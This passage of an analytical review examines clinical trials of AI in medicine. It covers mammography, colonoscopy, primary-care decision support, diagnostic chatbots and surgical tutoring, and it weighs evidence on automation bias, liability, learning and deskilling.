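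The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Radiologists using AI found 12 more high-grade in situ cancers (cancers that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue) and no more of the lowest grade. They also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the other group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening rounds should help to settle the question, because fewer cancers should turn up later in the AI group if AI found them early. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that this follow-up and a cost-effectiveness analysis are still needed. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or directly measure overdiagnosis.

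Radiologists in MASAI often overruled the AI. The program flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, but radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged, or about 255. If they had recalled all of them, total recalls would have risen by about 400, or more than a third. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to have the final say. That is plausible, but the number of dismissed flags doesn't show how many of the roughly 400 women who weren't recalled had cancer. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone.

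The trial also cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the recall instruction, because the AI group had all three. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience, so a clinic using the procedure with less experienced radiologists could get different results.

### Prompts that a doctor can check by looking

In colonoscopy, a detection program analyses the live video and marks possible polyps while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. Sánchez describes a 685-patient trial by Repici and colleagues. The adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, was 54.8% with the program and 40.4% without it. In a 1,058-patient trial by Wang and colleagues, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%.

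Most of the gain in Repici's trial came from small adenomas. Doctors found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients when they used the program and 26.5% when they didn't. For adenomas of 6 to 9 mm, the rates were 10.6% and 5.8%. Many small adenomas never become cancer, so finding more of them doesn't necessarily save more lives. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died from it.

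These results are much better than those for diagnosis with a chatbot, probably in large part because the output is easier to check. As with a marked aneurysm, the doctor has only one spot to examine, and she can stop, rinse the area and look from another angle. If she removes the polyp, a pathologist examines it and she learns what it was. A false alarm usually takes her a few seconds.

To check an LLM's suggestion of a pulmonary embolism, a physician has to reconsider the whole case or order a scan, whereas a doctor can check a marked polyp by looking at the colonoscopy video. A wrong diagnosis can also displace the right one, because the physician will usually treat the patient for whichever seems most likely. A false mark on the video doesn't rule out a real polyp elsewhere, although it may briefly distract the doctor from it.

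A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but often can't tell by looking whether it is cancer. Finding out takes more images or a biopsy, so a false alarm can put a woman through further tests.

Even in colonoscopy, quick checking has limits. The program can't mark a polyp that a fold hides from the camera, and doctors who get used to the marks may become worse at finding polyps without them.

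### A safety net for clinic notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship, and who often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda's AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o each time she finishes part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. She then sees one of three signals:

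- a green tick if the model has no concerns
- a yellow bell, which she can open or ignore
- a red pop-up, which she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to follow the advice.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. An earlier version gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and in many cases didn't act on correct advice. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Red alerts about incomplete histories also appeared too often, so Penda made the threshold more lenient to stop clinicians from ignoring them.

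Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the physicians could judge only what the clinician had written down, so better notes could look like better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the investigators worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

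Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), which Ranji cites in his argument about patients' health. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

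After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the odds were higher with AI Consult. The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. Only about 2% of patients in each group had treatment failure, so even a useful tool could not have lowered the rate by much.

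Experts who reviewed notes from 2,000 visits more often rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. The tool may have changed what clinicians wrote more than what they did, although the prescribing figures come from too few patients to rule out a moderate effect.

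Clinicians seem to have erred mainly by relying too little on the AI's advice, as the endoscopists in Roser's study did, and this may be another reason for the small effect. Across 1,000 red alerts, the experts judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Some clinicians may have had good but unrecorded reasons for not following the advice fully, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

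A 14-day outcome can also miss real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a heart murmur in an infant and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day and credits AI Consult. If she had sent the child home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would then have recorded no treatment failure. This is a single case, but a longer follow-up could show how often such benefits occur.

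### Faster consultations and faster diagnoses

An LLM can also interview the patient before the doctor does. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients spent about three and a half minutes answering its questions. PreA then wrote a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and suggested tests. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation.

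Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't, a difference of 76 seconds. The specialist spent about 11 seconds longer reading the PreA report than the control group's report, which gave only age and sex. Patients who had used PreA found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

Tao and colleagues then looked for signs that the specialists had copied the AI. They had shown the report on the patient's phone to prevent direct copying. They also used a program to distinguish the notes of doctors who had seen a report from those of doctors who hadn't, and it did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the AI's content directly.

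That conclusion is too strong. The two groups of notes may look alike because doctors reasoned independently, or because they followed the AI in cases where they would have written the same thing anyway. The notes were also often too sparse to learn much from. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in about two thirds of the cases examined, but in most of the rest the specialist had recorded no diagnosis. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful for their decisions, and most of those 72 valued its suggested diagnoses.

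The similarity also means that the trial found no sign of better decisions. Reviewers rated PreA's reports much higher than the specialists' notes, averaging 4.49 out of 5 for diagnosis compared with 2.49. The gap may partly reflect how little a doctor writes in a three-minute consultation. Nobody checked which diagnoses turned out to be correct.

Another trial, ALLIANCE, found that physicians using AI diagnosed cases faster but not more accurately. It tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM system that hospitals can already buy. The system received the European Union's CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use, in March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomised 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with Prof. Valmed or with their usual resources. The cases were written descriptions rather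 than live patients.

Physicians took an average of 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds without it. Their leading diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time with it and 35.0% without it. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, which is what it would score if it always got one of the three cases right and the other two wrong. The result may therefore depend heavily on which cases the investigators chose.

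Physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used Prof. Valmed. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% and their accuracy from 22% to 33%, so the gap between the two grew from 17 to 24 points. A physician who is too sure of a diagnosis may stop looking for alternatives, and may stop sooner if she gets the answer in half the time.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

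Trials report how often clinicians follow an AI, but observations and interviews can show how they deal with a disagreement. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital that used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgement without giving a reason, which left the radiologist less certain.

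Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently used the AI's results in their final decisions, and they worked to understand how its findings related to their own. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't, and made their decisions largely without the AI. A hospital could record all three departments as using AI, although in two of them it added work without affecting the diagnosis. Investigating each disagreement takes time, so a department with a backlog of scans has a strong incentive to skip it.

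Treatment decisions leave more room for compromise. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 24 intensive care clinicians the records of real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, along with an AI's treatment recommendations. The clinicians sometimes ignored the AI or followed it completely, but often accepted one part of its advice and rejected or postponed another. For example, a doctor might give the recommended drug to raise blood pressure but wait before giving more fluid.

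This was a simulation, but Penda's clinicians did something similar with real patients when they partly followed 57% of red alerts. Measures such as RAIR and RSR, which depend on whether the clinician switched to the AI's answer, don't capture these compromises. Investigators have to judge the compromises by assessing the resulting treatment, as the experts in the Kenyan trial did.

When a clinician and an AI disagree, the possible consequences of an error can matter more than who is likely to be right. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about using AI to diagnose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One said that if the AI called a spot melanoma and she thought it was something less serious, she would still cut it out to be safe. None of the 17 had used AI with patients, so they were describing what they expected to do. Eleven worked at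 a clinic where Göndöcs is a director, which may have influenced their answers.

The dermatologist's policy is reasonable for a single patient, since a small scar is much better than a missed melanoma, but applying it to every patient could lead to many unnecessary operations. Suppose that a dermatologist and an AI each flag 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles, and that their errors are independent. If she removes every mole that either of them flags, she will catch 96% of melanomas but also remove 36% of harmless moles. If she never relies on the AI to rule out melanoma, using it can only lead to more operations.

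### Who answers for the decision?

All 17 dermatologists said the physician must be responsible for the diagnosis. The law often relies on a similar idea, but making a clinician responsible doesn't ensure that she can check the AI.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images, such as those used in mammography and colonoscopy, don't qualify.

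The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these rules in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The rules determine whether the FDA regulates the product, not whether a doctor who follows bad advice is liable for malpractice. They also concern what a clinician can review, which may be much more than she does review. The physicians in Chanda's study could read the passages behind every answer, but they still gave up correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

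The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on the person supervising the system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness alone may do little to prevent this bias, since flawed recommendations misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial.

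Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028.

If a patient sues, a jury may have to decide whether the clinician used the AI reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge physicians in short written cases. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted its advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, physicians gained no similar advantage by rejecting its advice.

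In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. People who read a short description on their own may decide differently from a real jury, which hears expert witnesses and discusses the case. But if radiologists expect to be judged this way, they have a reason to follow up AI findings they don't believe, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would.

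This pressure could undermine the benefit of giving clinicians the final say. The Swedish radiologists kept recalls down by dismissing about 400 of the AI's most serious flags. In a country where patients sue more often, each dismissed flag could become evidence against the radiologist if the woman was later found to have cancer. Radiologists there might recall many more healthy women to protect themselves.

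### Reducing physician review in stages

Some systems make decisions without a clinician reviewing each one. Sánchez describes a program that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

Utah is testing a more gradual approach to prescribing. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physician review becomes less strict as the number of prescriptions grows:

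| Prescriptions | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician approves each one before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | A physician checks a weekly sample |

Starting with acne limits the harm a mistake can do, and the early reviews should reveal common errors, but they can't rule out rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%.

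Even these figures depend on the physicians noticing every serious error. A physician who approves one sensible prescription after another may start approving them without checking, much as radiologists may stop checking a program whose first suggestions are all correct. Utah could test for this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, or by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the reviews and intercepting them before they reach a patient.

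## Can clinicians become better problem-solvers by working with AI?

People can learn from AI, but some designs improve their decisions only while they are using it. The clearest evidence comes from laypeople making choices about food and exercise, and from medical students training on a brain surgery simulator. In an experiment with practising physicians, however, the physicians kept believing an AI's wrong classification of patients even though they saw every patient's outcome.

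### How to tell learning from help

Clinicians who get more cases right with AI may have learned nothing from it. To find out whether they have learned, investigators have to test them on new cases without AI and compare them with a control group that spent the same time working without it.

Suppose that 40 trainee radiologists each judge 60% of a set of chest X-rays correctly. For three months, half of them read with an AI and half without. The AI group gets 80% right while using the AI, and 68% in a final test without it. Whether the AI contributed to that eight-point gain depends on the control group's score. If the control group also scores 68%, the gain came from practice. If it scores 74%, the AI group improved less than it would have without the AI.

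The result also depends on what the control group does. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a 2026 meta-analysis of training in simulated clinical tasks, included trials whose control groups received anything from expert teaching to written materials. An AI tutor that works better than written materials may still be worse than an expert teacher. The timing of the test matters too, because a trainee tested five minutes after her last lesson may have forgotten the material a month later.

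### What a learner needs from a case

To learn from a case, clinicians generally have to attempt it themselves, find out the outcome and understand the reason for any error. If a radiologist reads a film herself and misses a nodule behind the collarbone, she has made an error she can learn from. She then has to find out that the patient had a nodule and realise that the collarbone hid it, or she won't know what to do differently on the next film.

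Most AI evidence supplies only part of this:

| What the radiologist gets | Her own attempt | Outcome | Reason for her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label before she reads the film | Often skipped | No | No |
| AI label after she has answered | Yes | Only the AI's opinion | No |
| AI label and heat map after she has answered | Yes | Only the AI's opinion | Perhaps, if the map shows where she failed to look |
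| Explanation without a label | Yes | No | A hint before she answers |
| Biopsy result after she has answered | Yes | Yes | No |

A radiologist who treats an AI label as the patient's actual outcome, rather than as an opinion, will learn the AI's mistakes along with its correct answers.

### Giving the reason and withholding the answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested which kinds of help teach people something. Participants recruited online looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what the participant already knew, the second came with help in some conditions, and the third was a test without help.

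The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that a participant achieved. Someone who rose from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. Each of three experiments compared one AI design with two kinds of feedback without AI, which participants received after answering. One told them only whether they were right, and the other added a short explanation.

| AI design | Improvement while the AI helped | Learning with AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" with an explanation |
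|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation first | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs improved people's choices while the AI was helping. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught them measurably more than hearing "right" or "wrong" did. Gajos and Mamykina found the same result when they repeated the experiment on a new sample. They took the idea from research on navigation aids, in which people who saw only their position on a map learned the route better than people who also saw arrows showing where to turn.

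The middle row is surprising because participants made their own attempt, then saw the right answer and the reason for it, and still learned nothing measurable. People learned a good deal from the same kind of explanation when they were also told definitively whether their answer was right. Perhaps participants in the middle row needed that confirmation because they knew the AI could be wrong. Or they may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the reason. Either way, a hospital can't assume that asking clinicians to answer first will teach them anything, even if it protects them from anchoring.

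Gajos and Mamykina never compared the AI designs directly, so the case for showing the explanation alone depends on how each design compared with the same two kinds of feedback. The screens also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the first two. The simulated AI was always right, and the whole session typically took about six minutes. People who enjoy hard thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.39 versus 0.26).

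In radiology, the equivalent would be a program that displays the prompt "compare the areas behind the two collarbones" and leaves the radiologist to decide whether anything is there. This would suit practice on old films with known diagnoses. Withholding an answer that is probably right is harder to justify when a patient is waiting.

### Explaining the mistake people are likely to make

A conventional explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, including points the user already knows. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried explaining only the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably make. Their 628 participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians.

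The participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. In one case, a retired 62-year-old woman wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests Pilates. A second model, trained on laypeople's earlier answers, predicts that many people would choose resistance training. The explanation states that resistance training may build more muscle, but focuses on flexibility, where Pilates is better.

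Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with the help assigned to their group, then another five alone. The scores on the last five, adjusted for the first five, were:

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI choice with a conventional explanation | 39% |
| AI choice contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| AI choice contrasted with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
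| AI choice contrasted with the predicted human choice | 47% |

The most useful comparison is between 47% and 39%, a statistically significant difference, because both groups had the same AI and differed only in the explanation. The three kinds of contrast did not differ clearly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting people's mistakes works better than asking for their answer first. The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20% with AI but did not apply that rule to the group without it.

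Better learning did not make people better at catching the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and participants followed its wrong advice 58% of the time, whether they saw the conventional explanation or the predicted contrast. In those cases, the contrast gave them a persuasive reason for a bad choice. People still learned on balance, probably because most of the lessons were correct.

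How much people learned was also unrelated to how competent they felt afterwards. If a hospital asks its doctors whether an AI system has improved their skills, their answers may therefore be a poor guide to whether it has.

For the 70-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness, a contrast might explain why a clot is more likely than pneumonia and leave out her low oxygen level, because both diagnoses would account for it. Doctors may benefit less than these participants, who were laypeople and had a lot to learn, getting only about 30% of the exercise questions right on their own. The laypeople's mistakes were also similar enough for one model to predict, whereas experienced doctors' mistakes may vary more from one doctor to another.

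### AI tutors in simulated surgery

A surgical simulator can show a student exactly how much healthy tissue she removed and how hard she pressed. This solves the problem of outcome feedback, at least for what it measures. A research group at McGill University in Montreal has used one to test AI tutoring in a series of randomised trials with medical students.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), 70 students each removed a simulated brain tumour five times. Between attempts, one group got feedback from an AI tutor, one got feedback from a senior trainee neurosurgeon watching remotely on a screen, and one got none. The AI tutor assessed four measures. Students had to reach an expert level on the two safety measures (bleeding and the force of the forceps) before moving on to the two measures of how they moved the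 instruments. If they fell short on any measure, the tutor showed them videos of how to improve.

All the students then did a longer, more realistic operation, and a separate AI program scored their performance from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Students with the AI tutor scored 0.53 higher than those with the human teacher and 0.49 higher than those with no feedback. Experts who watched the recordings without knowing who had taught whom saw much less difference. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.63 for the AI tutor, 4.40 for the human teacher and 3.86 for no feedback, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

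The program may have detected skill that the experts overlooked. But the tutor and the scoring program both score students on measurements from the simulator, and the human teachers didn't know which measurements counted, so the students may partly have learned how to get a high score from the program.

A later analysis of the same students, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023), supports both interpretations. It covered 180 other measures of how they operated. Students with the AI tutor damaged less healthy tissue, although nobody had directly taught them this. They also moved their dominant hand more slowly than experts do, and by the end they removed tumour more slowly than students who had received no feedback. The tutor had taught them caution, but operating more slowly on a real patient has its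 own risks.

#### Ahead with the tutor on, level with it off

The next trial shows why the unaided test matters. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) tested the group's own AI tutor, which speaks to students during the operation. It checks five measures every 0.2 seconds and gives an instruction when the student has strayed too far from the expert level for at least a second. The trial assigned 97 students to this tutor, to a human teacher in the room, or to feedback only after each attempt.

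On the fifth practice operation, while the tutor was still coaching, the AI group scored 0.33 higher than the group with a human teacher and 0.27 higher than the group given feedback afterwards. On the realistic operation, which everyone did without help, the three groups scored −0.23, −0.26 and −0.34 respectively, and the differences could easily be due to chance. A trial that ended after the fifth practice operation would have shown a clear advantage for AI that was not evident when everyone worked without help.

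Expert ratings of the realistic operation were more favorable to the tutor. They averaged 4.30 for the AI group, 4.11 for the group with a human teacher and 3.47 for the group that received feedback only afterwards. The difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, but the two experts hardly agreed about individual students.

#### Giving the AI's measurements to a teacher

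Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, used the same system to inform a human teacher. They assigned 88 students to three groups and analysed the results of 87. In the first group, the AI gave its instructions aloud. In the second, a trainee neurosurgeon saw the AI's alerts and read out its exact words. In the third, he saw the same alerts but could explain the problem in his own way.

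On the realistic operation, which students again did without help, the three groups' average scores were −0.35, −0.32 and −0.14. The third group scored statistically significantly higher than both of the others, though only barely so against the second. This fits the idea that learners need to know why they made an error. The AI detected that a student was pressing too hard, and the teacher could explain why she was doing it and what to try next.

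The trial can't establish that, because one teacher taught everyone in the third group, and he may have been better than the two people who taught the second. The three groups' overall scores also did not differ significantly on the sixth and last practice operation, which everyone did without feedback. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired, but the students were presumably no less tired in the realistic operation that followed. The trial also had no untutored group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from practice.

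#### Tutors compared with teachers

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies with 268 participants. Expert ratings were 0.20 points higher with AI tutoring on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), which is probably too little to matter. That result depended mainly on one study with a high risk of bias. Computer-calculated scores did not differ significantly.

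Another 2026 review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, includes a trial by Sun and colleagues in which 124 third-year students learned from an AI tutor, from a human tutor or alone. The trial found no significant difference between the two kinds of tutor. An AI tutor that is only as good as a human one would still be useful, since students could practise with it when no surgeon is free to teach them. But all of these trials tested students on simulators, and the McGill trials tested them in the same session as the training, so none of them shows that AI tutoring makes surgeons operate better on patients months later.

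### Learning to diagnose

Diagnosis is harder to teach this way because a program can't measure a doctor's reasoning as it can measure the force on a pair of forceps. LLMs can discuss the reasoning, though, and teachers have begun to use them for practice cases, simulated patients and feedback. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 publications on such uses. Many were exploratory or descriptive, and together they reported too few comparable learning outcomes to combine. Some measured how accurately the LLM itself answered medical exam questions, which doesn't show whether anyone learns from using it.

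Practice cases are probably the most promising use. An emergency doctor may see a particular poisoning once in several years, but a program can give her ten cases in an afternoon. If a teacher has checked the cases, the correct diagnosis is known, so the feedback doesn't depend on the AI being right about a real patient. Fan and colleagues warn that trainees who use an LLM to get answers may weaken their own ability to list and rank possible diagnoses.

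In Everett's trial, physicians answered first and then read a comparison of their diagnoses with the AI's. This procedure has much of what a learner needs, but the trial measured only their performance on those cases. To test for learning, investigators could have trainees diagnose practice cases and then randomise them to see either the confirmed diagnosis alone or the confirmed diagnosis with an AI explanation of how it differs from their own answer. A month later, all the trainees would diagnose new cases without AI.

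### When physicians see every outcome

Practising doctors rarely have a tutor and learn mostly from what happens to their patients, so they should eventually lose confidence in an AI that is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with physicians recruited online, who averaged 13 years of experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new, unproven drug and 30 as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had, so the true effect was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

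The 105 physicians in this experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing; 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones, although the correct answer was zero for both.

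The treatment rates and recovery rates allow a rough calculation of what the average physician saw:

| Drug and label | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | True effect | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "high" | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 | 50 | 69.5 |
| Working drug, "low" | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 | 50 | 51 |
| Useless drug, "high" | 16 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 0 | 67.6 |
| Useless drug, "low" | 8 of 11 | 13 of 19 | 0 | 47.2 |

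#### How the labels seemed to prove themselves

With the working drug, about 20 of the 30 "high" patients recovered, compared with about 15 of the 30 "low" ones. The "high" patients did better only because more of them got the drug, but this made the labels appear to be right. Among patients who took the drug, the two groups recovered equally often.

Treating more of one group also leaves fewer untreated patients in that group for comparison. The average physician left only three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how often people recover without the drug. A physician could have found out by withholding the drug from more of them, but that would have seemed like bad medicine if she believed the label.

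With the useless drug, both groups recovered equally often overall, so a difference in recovery can't have misled anyone. But the physicians saw twice as many "high" patients take the drug and recover, 16 compared with eight. Vinas and colleagues argue that people tend to see a cause where a treatment and a recovery often occur together, and pay too little attention to patients who recover without treatment. Consistent with this, physicians who gave the useless drug more often also rated it as more effective. However, they may have given it more often because they already thought it worked.

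The ratings for the two drugs were nearly the same, although one worked and the other didn't. For the "high" patients, the ratings were close to 70, the percentage who recovered after taking either drug. The physicians may have been judging mainly by how often treated patients got better, but no one can tell from that whether a drug works without also knowing how untreated patients did.

#### How badly did the physicians reason?

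Believing the labels was easier to justify than believing in the useless drug. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates would often differ by 15 points through chance alone, so a physician who assumed that someone had tested the AI could reasonably have kept some faith in its labels after 60 patients. But the average rating of the useless drug can't be justified by chance, because the physicians had seen about 34 patients with the drug and 26 without it, and roughly the same share recovered in each group.

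The experiments had no group without labels, so they don't show how much of the belief in the useless drug came from the AI. People often overrate useless treatments for illnesses that usually get better anyway. We can safely attribute the gap of about 20 points between "high" and "low" patients to the labels, since nothing else distinguished the two groups. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this AI's reliability had no clear relationship to how they treated the patients.

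Real doctors know far more about their patients than a label, and may have medical reasons to doubt the label. In other respects, the experiment made learning easier than it is in a clinic, because the physicians immediately saw the outcome for every patient, including those they hadn't treated. A dermatologist who doesn't remove the moles that an AI classifies as harmless gets no pathology report on them, and may not find out for years if one is a melanoma. To learn whether the AI's classifications are right, she would need to remove some of those moles too, or her clinic would have to follow up the patients who kept them.

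## Does regular use of AI weaken clinicians' unaided skill?

It may, but the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from colonoscopy. In Poland, experienced endoscopists working without AI found fewer adenomas after their clinics introduced it than before. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

Clinicians can end up without a skill in several ways, and each takes a different kind of study to detect:

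| Problem | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill (deskilling) | An experienced endoscopist stops noticing small polyps that the program would have marked | Test doctors without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with doctors who never used it |
| Never acquiring a skill | A trainee who has always had the marks never learns to search the bowel systematically | Train one group with AI and another without it, then test both without it |
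| Acquiring a wrong skill | A trainee learns to pass over flat polyps because the program rarely marks them | Check whether doctors' unaided errors resemble the program's |

The physicians in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues picked up a false belief from a flawed tool. Studies of AI in routine care have mostly looked for a loss of unaided skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021, the clinics joined a trial of an AI program that detects polyps. The date of each colonoscopy determined whether the program was used.

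| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The figures exclude the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the program arrived, when the endoscopists were still getting used to it.

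Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, in unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced (6.2 per 100) as afterwards (6.3). The adenomas they stopped finding were therefore probably the less dangerous ones, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the true change could be as large as three per 100 in either direction.

### What else could have lowered the rate?

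On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may have worked faster as a result, but nobody collected data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

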